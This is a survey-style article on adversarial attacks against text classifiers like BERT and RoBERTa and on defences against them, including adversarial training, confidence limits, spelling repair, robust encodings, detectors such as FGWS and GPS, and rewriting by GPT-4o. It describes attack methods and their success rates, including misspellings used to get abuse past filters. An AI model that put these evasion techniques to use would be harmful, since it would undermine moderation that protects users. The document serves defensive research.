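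Researchers disagree about whether a real attacker needs to keep readers from noticing the changes. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) requires that people not easily notice them. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) distinguishes attacks that try to look the same as the original from attacks that try to mean the same. In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) reject the requirement that changes go unnoticed when the purpose is security. Someone who wants to post abuse needs the message to get past the filter and readers to understand it, but it doesn't matter if they notice the strange spelling.

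In an example from Chen and colleagues, the PWWS attack changed "toaster" to "wassailer" in a vulgar sentence, which lost most of its meaning. A real user would put a space inside the swear word and add a few harmless words at the end. Chen and colleagues rank fooling the detector, preserving the message and using few queries above small changes and good style in the attacker's priorities. They concede that spam and fake news work better when they read naturally.

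Dyrmishi and colleagues illustrate that last point with a fake news story in which an attack had produced the name "Donald Hobo". The story got past the detector but would convince nobody. Tonni and colleagues add the examples of phishing emails, whose recipients often know to look for clumsy writing, and fake reviews, which must seem to come from a customer.

Chen and colleagues also require the altered text to keep its message, so the disagreement is narrower than it first appears. Their argument justifies visible misspellings in abusive posts, because an insult only has to be understood and doesn't have to be believed, as a fake review does. It does not justify synonym attacks that garble the message.

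### Can a language model replace the human judges?

Studies with hundreds of participants are slow and expensive, and several papers from 2026 use a language model as the judge. *perturber* (2026), which describes a service for altering text, used Llama-3.3-70B to compare 313 pairs of texts. The model classified the meaning as preserved in 74 percent of word-level changes and in all formatting changes.

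*LBA* (2026) uses GPT-4o to assess five attacks that use only the target classifier's output labels. GPT-4o classified 91.5 percent of the original short film reviews correctly. The attacks scored between 60.6 and 66.2 percent on the paper's measure of whether the altered reviews kept their meaning. The weakness that Morris and colleagues found in 2020 therefore persists in newer attacks.

It is less clear how far such judges can be trusted. In *Brittlebench* (2026), GPT-4o agreed with three expert annotators 94 percent of the time on whether altered test questions kept their meaning. But nearly all the questions had kept it, so a judge that always answered "preserved" would also have scored well. Weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.678, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

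A language model used to judge whether the meaning has changed can also be misled by the attack. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested GPT-4o as an evaluator of long answers and found that DeepWordBug's misspellings made it 9 to 10 percent worse. A judge that misreads "terrib1e" may report a change of meaning where a person sees only a typing error, and so reject an attack that fooled the classifier.

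## Can training make a text classifier harder to fool?

Adversarial training is the more common of the two kinds of defence in Zhang and colleagues' survey. It can use altered texts, shifted embeddings or mixtures of synonyms. Other training methods limit the network's confidence or change how it represents each input, without altering the texts.

### Training against the worst change

Write θ for the network's parameters, A(x) for the perturbation set of a text x, and L for the loss. Adversarial training looks for

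min_θ E_(x, y) [ max_{x' ∈ A(x)} L(f_θ(x'), y) ]

where E is the average over the labelled texts. The inner step, the maximum, finds the permitted version of each text with the highest loss. The outer step, the minimum, adjusts θ to lower the loss on those versions. Suppose a review has three altered versions, with losses of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.1. The inner step picks the one at 1.1, and the outer step changes the parameters until its loss falls, say to 0.4. Another version may now have the highest loss, so the two steps alternate throughout training.

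With two classes, a loss below 0.69 means the network gives the correct label more than half the probability. If the maximum loss across all permitted changes to a review is below 0.69, none of those changes can make the network mislabel it. But this holds only for the true maximum, and training programs only estimate it. A weak search may stop at a loss of 0.4 when a version it never tried has a loss of 1.1.

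For images, the inner step takes a few gradient steps and ends in a valid picture, but for text it takes much more computation. In *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021) count an average of 6^108 (about 10^84) synonym combinations per IMDB review. An attack searches only a tiny part of that space, but even TextFooler needed an average of 1,134 queries per review against BERT. At that rate, a single pass through IMDB's 25,000 training reviews would take about 28 million runs of the network, compared with 25,000 in ordinary training. The next pass would need a new search, because the parameters would have changed.

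Random combinations of synonyms take almost no compute to generate, but they seldom include the ones most likely to fool a classifier. Dong, Ji and colleagues trained a classifier on combinations chosen to fool it. Under the genetic attack, it was 46 percentage points more accurate on IMDB than a classifier trained on random combinations. The difference was 7.8 points on entailment texts, which are shorter and so have fewer combinations.

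### Adding altered texts to the training data

A common shortcut is to run the attack only once. The defender trains a classifier in the usual way, attacks it, adds the altered texts to the training data under their original labels, and trains again. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, describe this kind of data augmentation as the simplest and most common form of adversarial training for text. The altered texts were chosen to fool the first classifier, so they may not be the worst cases for the second. Some alterations also change which label is correct, so the classifier learns from a few wrong labels.

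Data augmentation also depends on the defender knowing which attack to expect. Jia and Liang trained a question-answering system on paragraphs altered by AddSent, and it learned to resist them. They then changed the attack slightly, using different fake answers and putting the added sentence at the start of the paragraph instead of the end. Most of the gain disappeared, which suggests that the system had learned to ignore final sentences of a certain kind.

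Raina and colleagues found a similar pattern for classifiers. They trained DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, on short reviews of films that DeepWordBug had misspelt. Its accuracy under DeepWordBug rose from 20.11 to 37.43 percent, but under TextFooler's word swaps it rose only from 17.82 to 22.36 percent. Accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 88.96 to 87.12 percent.

Training on more altered texts helps only up to a point. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, added one to four altered versions of each sentence in SST-2, a set of film-review sentences. Robustness improved at first but levelled off around three or four versions per sentence. Each added version requires another successful attack, and the larger dataset takes longer to train on.

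*Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding* (2020) describes a variant that needs less computation because it swaps in random synonyms instead of running an attack. It draws new synonyms on each pass through the data, so the classifier sees many versions of each text while the dataset stays the same size. The method requires a list of synonyms, and random swaps may miss the combinations that a determined attacker would find.

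### Moving the embeddings

A gradient makes the inner step much cheaper if the altered input doesn't have to be a real text. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, join the embeddings of a review into one long list of numbers, s, and shift it by

r = ε · g / ‖g‖, where g = ∇_s L(f(s), y).

The shift r has length ε and points in the direction that raises the loss fastest. The network then trains on both s and s + r. Miyato and colleagues first rescale the embeddings to a fixed spread, because otherwise the network could make the shift harmless by learning larger embeddings.

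As in the gradient attacks on embeddings, the shifted point usually matches no word. The network can still train on it, because its later layers accept any list of numbers, but an attacker can't type it. Miyato and colleagues therefore say they do not intend their method as a defence. They use it to improve accuracy on ordinary texts, and it lowered an LSTM's error rate on IMDB from 7.39 to 6.21 percent.

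Random shifts of the embeddings lowered the error rate only to 7.20 percent. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the gradient, so it barely changes the loss. Adversarial training with gradient shifts also moved "bad" from the third-nearest neighbour of "good" to the nineteenth, because words with opposite meanings have to be further apart if a small shift is not to reverse the label.

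A single step gives only a rough estimate of the maximum. Projected gradient descent, a standard method for images, takes several:

δ_{t+1} = Π(δ_t + α · g_t / ‖g_t‖)

Here α is the length of each step, and Π shortens the perturbation to ε whenever its total length exceeds ε. With K steps, each parameter update takes K forward and backward passes through the network instead of one.

*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) uses each pass that calculates how to move the embeddings to also calculate how to adjust the parameters, with almost no extra computation. It averages these adjustments over all K points along the path and applies them together, so the network learns from K shifted versions of each text instead of one.

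Zhu and colleagues also aimed to improve accuracy on unaltered text, and FreeLB raised BERT's average score on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4. They note that adversarial training usually lowers image classifiers' accuracy on unaltered pictures, sometimes by 10 to 15 percent. They measured robustness only by how much the loss rose when they shifted the embeddings, and did not test any altered texts.

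They argue that an attacker who can move embeddings freely is strictly stronger than one who can only edit text. This is true only if the limit ε is large enough to include the replacement words. In the earlier toy model, "fine" lies 0.58 from "good", so training on shifts of up to 0.1 includes nothing close to that swap.

*Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced FreeLB++, which drops FreeLB's limit ε and takes more steps to widen the search. After t steps of length α, the perturbation can be at most tα long, so the number of steps now determines how far the search can go. Raising the limit from 0.01 to 1 in the original FreeLB increased BERT's accuracy on AG News under TextFooler from 30.5 to 45.8 percent, while clean accuracy fell only from 95.4 to 94.9 percent. Removing the limit gave the same results as setting it to 1, presumably because the steps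 never went that far.

The wider region did not help against every attack. Under BERT-Attack, accuracy was 43.6 percent with the narrow limit and 42.5 percent with the wide one. Using too many steps also lowered accuracy. FreeLB++'s clean accuracy peaked at five steps and its accuracy under attack peaked at 30, and both declined with more steps. Li, Xu and colleagues suggest that the shifted inputs eventually become too unlike the originals.

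These methods need no synonym list and no example of the attack, which is their main advantage over data augmentation. But they rely on robustness to shifts in the gradient's direction carrying over to real edits, which is not guaranteed. With 30 steps, each update also takes 30 passes through the network.

### Training on the space between synonyms

A defender who has a list of synonyms can fit the region to the words on it. Picture a board with a pin for every word, placed according to its embedding. "Good" is at (1.0, 0.2), "fine" at (0.7, −0.3) and "decent" at (0.8, 0.4). A rubber band stretched around the three pins forms a triangle, and the band and everything inside it make up the convex hull of the three words. Other shapes can also contain all three, but they take in more empty space:

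| Shape containing "good", "fine" and "decent" | Area |
|---|---|
| Circle centred on "good" and reaching "fine" | 1.07 |
| Upright rectangle | 0.21 |
| Convex hull | 0.08 |

The circle represents the shifts used in the previous methods. Most of the circle lies in directions where there are no synonyms, and training on those areas can reduce accuracy without stopping any attack. With hundreds of dimensions instead of two, the wasted space is far larger.

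Every point in the hull is a weighted average of the synonyms' embeddings v_j:

v = Σ_j w_j v_j, where w_j ≥ 0 and Σ_j w_j = 1.

Weights of 0.5 for "good", 0.3 for "fine" and 0.2 for "decent" give the point (0.87, 0.09). A program can use gradients to adjust the weights until the loss is high. A softmax keeps the weights positive and adding up to one, so the point never leaves the hull. Like a shifted embedding, a point inside the hull usually corresponds to no word. But every allowed replacement for a word lies in that word's hull, so a classifier that is correct everywhere in the hulls of a review's words is correct for every combination of listed synonyms. Training alone can't prove that the classifier is correct everywhere in the hulls.

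Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*, draw the starting weights at random from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces positive weights that add up to one. One setting controls whether most of the weight goes to a single word or is spread over several. Their method, DNE, then takes gradient steps that raise the loss and trains the network on every point along the way.

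When DNE classifies a new text, it makes 16 copies, moves each word to a random point in its hull, and averages the network's predictions. If an attacker has replaced "good" with "fine", DNE draws its points from the hull of "fine", which may barely overlap with that of "good". Zhou and colleagues therefore widen the hull during training to include synonyms of synonyms, at less than half the weight. In one test on IMDB, the full method had 75.4 percent accuracy under the genetic attack. Removing the wider hull lowered accuracy by 45 points, leaving out the gradient steps lowered it by 34.6, and using one copy instead of 16 lowered it by 9.4.

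DNE raised an LSTM's accuracy on IMDB under the genetic attack from 0.0 to 77.2 percent, while clean accuracy fell from 89.8 to 88.2 percent. Swapping in random synonyms, with the same averaging over copies, reached only 8.1 percent under the same attack. This may be partly because a point in the hull depends on several embeddings, so each update moves a whole group of synonyms together. Training on one replacement word at a time changes the embeddings separately and can pull synonyms apart.

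Dong, Ji and colleagues' method, ASCC, searches the same kind of hull but favours points close to real words. It subtracts a penalty from the loss that the search tries to raise:

penalty = α · (average over words of −Σ_j w_j log w_j)

The sum is the entropy of the weights, which is high when the weights are spread out and zero when one word has all the weight. For weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 it is 1.03, and for 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 it is 0.11. A mixture of synonyms, which no attacker could type, must therefore raise the loss considerably for the search to choose it over a single word. For a convolutional network on IMDB, the penalty at α = 10 raised accuracy under the PWWS attack from 61.6 to 75.7 percent.

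ASCC raised BERT's accuracy on IMDB under the genetic attack from 16.4 to 70.2 percent. But accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 92.2 to 77.5 percent, so the defended classifier got almost three times as many of them wrong. That would be a large loss for a service that rarely comes under attack. *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2021) offers a possible explanation: adversarial training can make a model such as BERT forget general features of language that it learned in pre-training.

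Much of ASCC's benefit seems to come from the embeddings. Dong, Ji and colleagues took the embeddings from a network trained with ASCC, froze them, and trained a new LSTM on them in the ordinary way. The new LSTM had 73.4 percent accuracy under the genetic attack, compared with 7.9 percent for an LSTM with standard embeddings, but its clean accuracy was lower, at 84.1 percent compared with 88.5.

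*Less is More* (2023) describes a variant that shifts weight towards words that make the text's word sequences rarer, instead of using the gradient to adjust the weights. This relies on the assumption that attacks also tend to make word sequences rarer.

DNE and ASCC both rely on the strong assumption that the defender knows roughly which synonyms the attacker will use. The experiments built the replacement lists for attack and defence in the same way, so the hulls already contained most or all of the words the attacker would try. Li, Xu and colleagues object that a real defender can't choose the attacker's synonyms. The hulls also don't cover misspellings or added sentences. Both methods also require extra computation, since ASCC takes ten gradient steps for each batch of training texts and DNE runs the network 16 times for every text it classifies.

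### Limiting the model's confidence

Label smoothing changes the answers that the network learns from. For C classes and a smoothing amount s, the target probability of class k is

q_k = (1 − s) · [k = y] + s / C

where the bracket is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. With two classes and s = 0.1, the targets are 95 and 5 percent instead of 100 and 0. Under ordinary labels, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two class scores grows, without limit. Under the smoothed labels it is lowest when the gap is about 2.9, and a wider gap raises it again. Wang, Xiao and colleagues describe a later version that adapts the targets to adversarial perturbations.

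Label smoothing shrinks the gap between a classifier's class scores. A smaller gap is easier to reverse if changing a word still moves the scores by the same amount, so label smoothing helps only if it also makes the scores respond less to each change. It requires no assumptions about the attacker and adds almost no computation to training.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Flooding-X*, stop the training loss from reaching zero. They replace the loss J with

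J' = |J − b| + b

where b is the flood level. With b = 0.1, a loss of 0.3 stays at 0.3, and training lowers it as usual. A loss of 0.04 becomes 0.16, and the only way to reduce that number is to let J rise. Around the flood level, training therefore alternates between lowering and raising the loss. Liu, Zheng and colleagues show that one step down followed by one step up, each with learning rate η, has approximately this effect on the parameters:

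θ → θ − (η² / 2) ∇_θ ‖g‖²

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters. The two steps almost cancel, and the remainder shortens the gradient. The network drifts towards a region where small changes in its parameters have little effect on the loss.

But an attacker changes the text, not the parameters, so this derivation doesn't explain why the classifier should resist altered words. To support the connection, Liu, Zheng and colleagues added random noise to the embeddings, and they report that the loss changed most smoothly under Flooding-X. This is fairly weak evidence, since Miyato and colleagues found random shifts to be much milder than shifts along the gradient. Attacks on trained classifiers provide better evidence. In these tests, Liu, Zheng and colleagues report that BERT's accuracy under attack rose by 100 to 400 percent.

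If the flood level b is too high, the network never learns the task properly, and if it is too low, flooding has no effect. Flooding-X sets the level by comparing the gradients from different batches of training texts. When the gradients begin to point in opposing directions, an update that lowers the loss on one batch raises it on another, which suggests that the network is starting to memorise individual examples. The training loss at that stage becomes the flood level. Flooding-X needs no altered texts or knowledge of the attack, and takes about as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning. It worked better on small datasets, which a network memorises more easily.

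Raina and colleagues instead raise the temperature T, the number that divides the class scores, during training. Distillation also does this, but their method uses no second network. When the correct class scores 4 above the other class, the loss is 0.02 at T = 1 but 0.51 at T = 10, so training at the higher temperature keeps pushing the scores apart.

A high training temperature favours wide gaps between class scores, whereas label smoothing favours narrow ones. Changing the gaps is not enough on its own, because how strongly the scores respond to a new word also matters. A network trained at a high temperature could widen its gaps by multiplying all its scores by ten, and every altered text that fooled it before would still fool it. Raina and colleagues nevertheless report real gains against attacks that the network had not trained on, both from the temperature alone and in combination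 with adversarial training. They also warn that extreme confidence can hide a classifier's weaknesses from an attack without removing them. Raising the temperature adds almost no computation and requires no assumptions about the attacker.

### Removing the dominant direction

Wang, Xiao and colleagues' own method, PuRe, changes the network's representation of each text. After its last layer, BERT has one list of numbers for every token, and these lists tend to share a dominant direction. PuRe finds that direction, the first principal component, and removes it. If X is the table of token representations, with one row per token, and v_1 is a column of length one that points along the dominant direction, then

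X → X − (X v_1) v_1ᵀ.

Suppose a text has three tokens, at (3, 1), (3, 0) and (3, −1). The dominant direction is (1, 0), and removing it leaves (0, 1), (0, 0) and (0, −1). This eliminates the 3 that all the tokens share and keeps their differences. PuRe does this for every text, both in training and in use, then combines the remaining numbers into one representation of the text using a form of attention with no learned parameters.

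Wang, Xiao and colleagues point out that very common words tend to line up with the dominant direction. They hypothesize that attackers can exploit such a predictable direction, and that more evenly spread representations have fewer weaknesses. On SST-2, PuRe raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler attacks from 6.32 to 30.37 percent, while accuracy on unaltered text fell from 92.09 to 90.88 percent.

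Their further tests only partly support the hypothesis. Removing the dominant direction without the attention step gave 10.27 percent, and the attention step without the removal gave 16.09 percent, so the gain comes mostly from combining them. PuRe estimates the direction with a fast, randomised method. Calculating it exactly lowered accuracy under TextFooler by almost six points, to 24.49 percent. Wang, Xiao and colleagues suspect that the randomness makes it harder to craft an attack. If so, an attacker might overcome part of the gain by averaging the results of repeated queries.

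PuRe needs only ordinary fine-tuning, with no altered texts, synonym list or knowledge of the attack. However, the defender must be able to modify and retrain the model, which rules out models available only through an online service. PuRe was also less effective on Qwen2.5, a newer model that generates text. Removing one direction raised its accuracy under TextFooler from 5.66 to 9.06 percent. Removing three raised it to 13.18 percent but lowered clean accuracy from 93.47 to 91.16 percent. All the models tested had fewer than a billion parameters.

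## Can altered text be repaired or flagged before classification?

A defender can also repair or screen each text before it reaches the classifier, instead of changing the classifier as PuRe and the other training methods do. The discreteness of text helps here. A program can map "terrib1e" back to "terrible" because "terrib1e" is in no dictionary and few words are one letter away from it. An altered pixel is harder to spot, since a value raised by one level is as valid as the old one. The program can also map a rare synonym to a common one. Both mappings leave the attacker with fewer distinct inputs to try. Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) point out in *Robust Encodings* that a comparable defence for images, which rounds pixel values, works on handwritten digits but poorly on other pictures.

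### Restoring misspelt words

Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues write in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) that spelling checkers can easily detect character-level attacks. But repairing the misspellings is harder. For *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (2019), Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton misspelt nearly all the longer words in a set of film reviews, then ran the reviews through After the Deadline, the best free checker they could find. It got 11.2% of the words wrong.

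One defence puts a word recogniser in front of the classifier. It describes each word by its first letter, its last letter and a count of each letter in between. Swapping two inner letters doesn't change this description, so "beautiful" and "beuatiful" have the same one. Dropping or adding an inner letter changes only one count. A recurrent network then uses the description and the surrounding words to predict the intended word. It trains on text that a program has misspelt and needs no sentiment labels, so one recogniser can serve several classifiers.

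The recogniser covers 10,000 words and marks all others as unknown. Pruthi and colleagues tried three ways of handling unknown words: passing them on unchanged, replacing them with the neutral word "a", and sending them to a second recogniser with 78,470 words. The table gives BERT's accuracy on SST film-review sentences, in percent, when the attacker could add, drop, swap or mistype one or two inner letters:

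| Defence | Words misread | No attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 |
| Adversarial training | – | 89.6 | 47.0 | 20.2 |
| After the Deadline | 11.2 | 89.0 | 67.0 | 55.0 |
| Recogniser, unknown words unchanged | 10.2 | 89.8 | 68.0 | 58.5 |
| Recogniser, second recogniser | 6.9 | 89.3 | 73.0 | 67.5 |
| Recogniser, neutral word | 10.6 | 88.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 |

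The second recogniser misread the fewest words, but the neutral word gave the best protection. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to lower sensitivity, which they define as the number of different outputs an attacker can produce divided by the number of misspellings tried. Sensitivity was 11.3 percent with the neutral word, 14.7 percent with the second recogniser and 30.3 percent when unknown words went through unchanged.

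The attacker in these tests tries every permitted single edit until the label flips. The search apparently runs on the recogniser and classifier together, since sensitivity would otherwise hardly matter. If so, knowing how the recogniser works would not help an attacker limited to one such edit. For two edits the search is greedy, so it may miss some successful attacks.

Repair can also lower accuracy on text that has not been attacked. On 200 sentence pairs from MRPC, a test of whether two sentences are paraphrases, replacing unknown words with a neutral word lowered BERT's accuracy from 89 to 84 percent, because it replaced correctly spelt names. Leaving unknown words unchanged did not lower accuracy on the same pairs.

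### Giving many spellings one code

"Aut" could be a misspelling of "at" or of "aunt". A spelling corrector has to guess, and a wrong guess can mislead the classifier. Jones and colleagues avoid the guess by giving each group of similar words a single code and passing only the codes to the classifier. If "at" and "aunt" share a code, the classifier receives the same input whichever word the writer meant.

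With one code for the whole dictionary, no misspelling could change anything, but the classifier would learn nothing from the text. With a separate code for every word, the classifier would keep all the information, but "aut" could again end up with the wrong code. Jones and colleagues call the two competing goals stability and fidelity:

Stab = −Σ_i ρ_i · |B_i|

Fid = −Σ_i ρ_i · ‖v_i − μ_c(i)‖²

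Here ρ_i is the frequency of word i in ordinary text, and B_i is the set of codes that the word and its permitted misspellings can reach. The vector v_i has a one in the position for word i and zeros elsewhere, and μ_c(i) is the average of these vectors over the word's group, weighted by frequency. For a group of two words, the loss of fidelity is 2ρ_1ρ_2 / (ρ_1 + ρ_2). Merging two words that each make up 0.5 percent of a text loses 0.005, while merging a word at 0.9 percent with one at 0.1 percent loses 0.0018. For a given combined frequency, the loss is therefore smaller when a rare word is merged with a common one.

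The program starts with every word in its own group. It repeatedly makes the merger that most increases γ · Fid + (1 − γ) · Stab, with γ = 0.3, and stops when no merger helps. The code for a group is its most common word, so if "abet" is grouped with "at", BERT receives "at" for both.

Jones and colleagues allowed the attacker one edit in every word, as long as the first and last letters stayed the same. Even "the movie was miserable" then has 431,842,320 possible versions. But for 66 percent of the sentences in SST-2, all the versions produce the same sequence of codes, and most of the others have only a few sequences. This made it practical to test every sequence and count a sentence as correct only if BERT classified all of them correctly. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the average taken over six language tasks:

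| System | SST-2, unaltered | SST-2, altered | Average, unaltered | Average, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 93.8 | 8.7 | 86.2 | 6.6 |
| BERT with Pruthi and colleagues' recogniser | 89.6 | 53.2 | 78.2 | 35.3 |
| BERT with robust encodings | 83.1 | 80.7 | 76.1 | 71.3 |

The attack on the first two systems was a limited beam search, so their true worst-case accuracy is probably even lower. The figures for robust encodings are already worst-case accuracy. Even an attacker who knows every code could lower them only by going beyond the permitted edits, for example by changing a first letter or adding a sentence.

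This protection lowers accuracy on unaltered text by about ten percentage points. Accidental typos of the permitted kind lower it only slightly further. Rare words are handled worse because they often get the same code as a common word. The groups cover the 100,000 most frequent words in a collection of American English, and a string more than one edit away from every listed word becomes a blank. Dialect words and unusual names are probably the most affected, but the averages don't show them separately.

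### Replacing rare words with common ones

Synonym attacks get past spelling checkers, but the replacement words tend to be rarer than the originals. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) measured this for PWWS attacks on IMDB reviews in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*. The replacements were about 12 times rarer in the training data than the original words, based on an average natural log frequency of 4.4 compared with 6.9.

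Their method, FGWS, undoes such replacements and checks whether the classifier's answer changes. RoBERTa, a version of BERT with improved training, rated "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" positive with 99.9 percent confidence. PWWS changed "smart" to "impertinent" and "sweet" to "odoriferous", and RoBERTa switched to negative with 56.3 percent confidence. FGWS then takes these steps:

1. It picks out words that are rarer in the training data than a set threshold, here "impertinent" and "odoriferous".
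2. For each one, it collects synonyms from WordNet and the nearest neighbours in a set of embeddings.
3. It substitutes the most common candidate if that is more common than the word in the text. This restores "smart" and "sweet".
4. It classifies the new text and measures how far the confidence in the first answer has fallen. Confidence in "negative" drops from 56.3 to 0.1 percent, or by 56.2 points.
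5. It flags the text if the drop exceeds a second threshold.

Mozes and colleagues set the second threshold so that FGWS would flag at most 10 percent of unaltered texts in a validation set. On the test texts, RoBERTa and FGWS had these results, in percent:

| Dataset and attack | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy after substitution | Altered texts flagged | Unaltered texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
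| IMDB, genetic attack | 47.7 | 80.6 | 81.5 | 9.3 |
| IMDB, PWWS | 41.0 | 75.4 | 76.4 | 9.3 |
| SST-2, genetic attack | 40.8 | 61.7 | 57.0 | 11.4 |
| SST-2, PWWS | 57.4 | 78.2 | 65.6 | 11.4 |

A false-alarm rate of 9.3 percent is a serious problem if attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 reviews have been altered with PWWS. FGWS would flag about 76 of them, along with about 921 unaltered reviews, so only one flagged review in 13 would be an attack. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attacks.

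Names and specialised words can cause false alarms. In one unaltered review, FGWS changed "tony hawk", a skateboarder's name, to "kevin pitch", and "techno" to "music", and RoBERTa's label flipped. In another, "i wholeheartedly recommend this dvd" became "i disagree recommend this dvd". Typing errors and dialect words are also rare in training data, so they could have the same effect. A service that used FGWS only to rewrite texts, not to flag them, would be less affected. Rewriting all the unaltered texts lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by 0.2 points on IMDB and 1.8 points on SST-2.

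The attacks in these experiments targeted the classifier without FGWS. Mozes and colleagues leave open how well FGWS would work if the replacement words were not noticeably rarer than the original words.

### Detecting first and correcting afterwards

*TextShield* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) looks for signs of an attack in the classifier's gradients instead of in word frequencies. Attacks concentrate on the words that most influence the prediction, so the pattern of influence across a text may reveal an attack. TextShield calculates each word's influence in four ways, the simplest being the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to the word's embedding. A separate small LSTM processes each of the four resulting sequences, and a final layer combines their outputs to predict whether the text has been attacked.

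If the verdict is "altered", a corrector replaces the most influential words with their most common synonyms. A word counts as influential if its score R satisfies

R > R_min + β · (R_max − R_min)

where R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest scores in the text. With β = 0.4, the best setting, and scores from 0.1 to 0.6, the corrector replaces every word that scores above 0.3. (The paper's appendix describes β the wrong way round. According to the formula, raising β means replacing fewer words.)

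BERT's accuracy on texts altered by PWWS rose from 40.7 to 88.6 percent on IMDB, from 68.0 to 90.0 percent on AG News, and from 34.3 to 69.0 percent on questions from Yahoo Answers. Accuracy on unaltered text fell from 92.3 to 88.3 percent on IMDB, but by less than two points on the other two datasets.

The detector learns from labelled examples of altered text. Shen and colleagues left the attack they were testing out of these examples, but some of the remaining attacks were closely related to it. When they tested the genetic attack, the training examples included texts from an improved version of it. BERT-Attack was harder to defend against. Even with its texts among the training examples, TextShield reached only 63.0 percent on AG News. Detection was also weaker for altered characters and whole sentences, and Shen and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows about TextShield. The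 results on unaltered text don't include a false-alarm rate, so it is unclear how often the corrector rewrites unaltered reviews.

### Detecting an unfamiliar attack

A detector is more useful if it also recognises attacks that were not in its training data. Tuck and Verma (2026), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, rely on the idea that altered texts tend to lie close to the boundary between two classes, where the model's representation is unstable. GPS ranks the words by gradient, hides the top 20 one at a time, and measures how far the embedding of the whole text moves:

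s_k = 1 − cos(e, e_k)

Here e is the embedding of the full text and e_k is its embedding with word k hidden. The average movement was 0.028 for altered texts and 0.014 for unaltered ones. Hiding random words produced nearly the same ratio, so the instability seems to affect the whole text. An LSTM reads the movements and gradient scores in word order and decides whether the text is altered. The table shows how often it was right, in percent, for RoBERTa and then DeBERTa:

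| Dataset | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 88.7; 88.4 | 84.5; 83.9 | 89.5; 89.7 |
| IMDB | 91.9; 85.9 | 84.5; 75.5 | 95.8; 96.8 |
| Yelp | 89.9; 91.7 | 83.6; 87.0 | 92.7; 93.1 |

Tuck and Verma summarise these results as over 85 percent accuracy, but five of the six BERT-Attack figures are lower. The detector had also been trained on the attacks used in these tests.

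The tests on unfamiliar attacks use F1, which combines the share of altered texts flagged with the share of flags that are correct. A GPS detector trained on TextFooler scored 0.915 on DeepWordBug and 0.839 on BERT-Attack. One trained on DeepWordBug scored only 0.649 on BERT-Attack, below the 0.667 that flagging every text would score on an evenly mixed set. GPS can therefore detect attacks it wasn't trained on, provided that its training examples are similar enough.

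GPS also needs access to the model's gradients. Tuck and Verma did not test it against an attacker who knows how it works, and they do not report a separate false-alarm rate. If half the test texts were altered, 88.7 percent accuracy would be consistent with any false-alarm rate from zero to 22.6 percent.

### Masking, purifying and rewriting

Replacing a suspicious word with a blank is safer than replacing it with the wrong word, but the classifier has to be able to handle blanks. In *Defensive Dual Masking for Robust Adversarial Defense*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore insert blanks into the training texts. When the classifier is in use, their method finds suspicious tokens and replaces them with blanks. They report that it outperformed the best existing defences on four datasets and against four attacks. Similar masking can also support proofs of robustness.

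Purification, an idea from image defences, tries to remove a perturbation without first identifying it. Dang and Ma (2026), in *Breaking the Adversarial Robustness-Performance Trade-off in Text Classification via Manifold Purification*, apply it to the embedding of a whole text. Their system learns where the embeddings of ordinary texts lie, detects embeddings outside this region, and moves them back by the shortest path. The result doesn't have to correspond to a real sentence, because the classifier works directly from the embedding. Dang and Ma report the best robustness so far on three datasets, with slightly higher accuracy on unaltered text. Even with a higher average, accuracy could fall on unusual but unaltered writing, which may also lie outside the learned region. Success against standard attacks also doesn't show how well the system would resist an attacker who knows how it works.

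A large language model can purify the text itself by rewriting it. *Adversarial Text Purification* (2024) reports that this improved classifiers' performance under attack by over 65 percent. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Reformulation is All You Need*, have GPT-4o produce a paraphrase, a summary and a translation into another language and back. The classifier labels all three, and the majority wins. A misspelling or odd synonym that happened to fool the classifier is unlikely to survive in most of the versions. The table gives accuracy in percent:

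| Defence | No attack | DeepWordBug | PWWS | TextBugger | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.70 | 15.52 | 12.27 | 27.44 | 4.69 |
| GPT-4o rewrites | 92.06 | 89.53 | 81.95 | 88.81 | 79.06 |
| GPT-2 rewrites | 88.81 | 85.92 | 76.53 | 80.14 | 74.01 |

Jiang and colleagues label these results as RoBERTa on AG News in one place and BERT on SST-2 in another. All the percentages are consistent with a sample of 277 texts. If that was the sample size, the gain on unaltered text from GPT-4o's rewrites is one text.

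Three small models, trained to imitate GPT-4o on 10,000 sentences, produce the GPT-2 rewrites. They let a defender keep private texts on its own computers and avoid three requests to GPT-4o for every text, but they lower accuracy by about three points when there is no attack.

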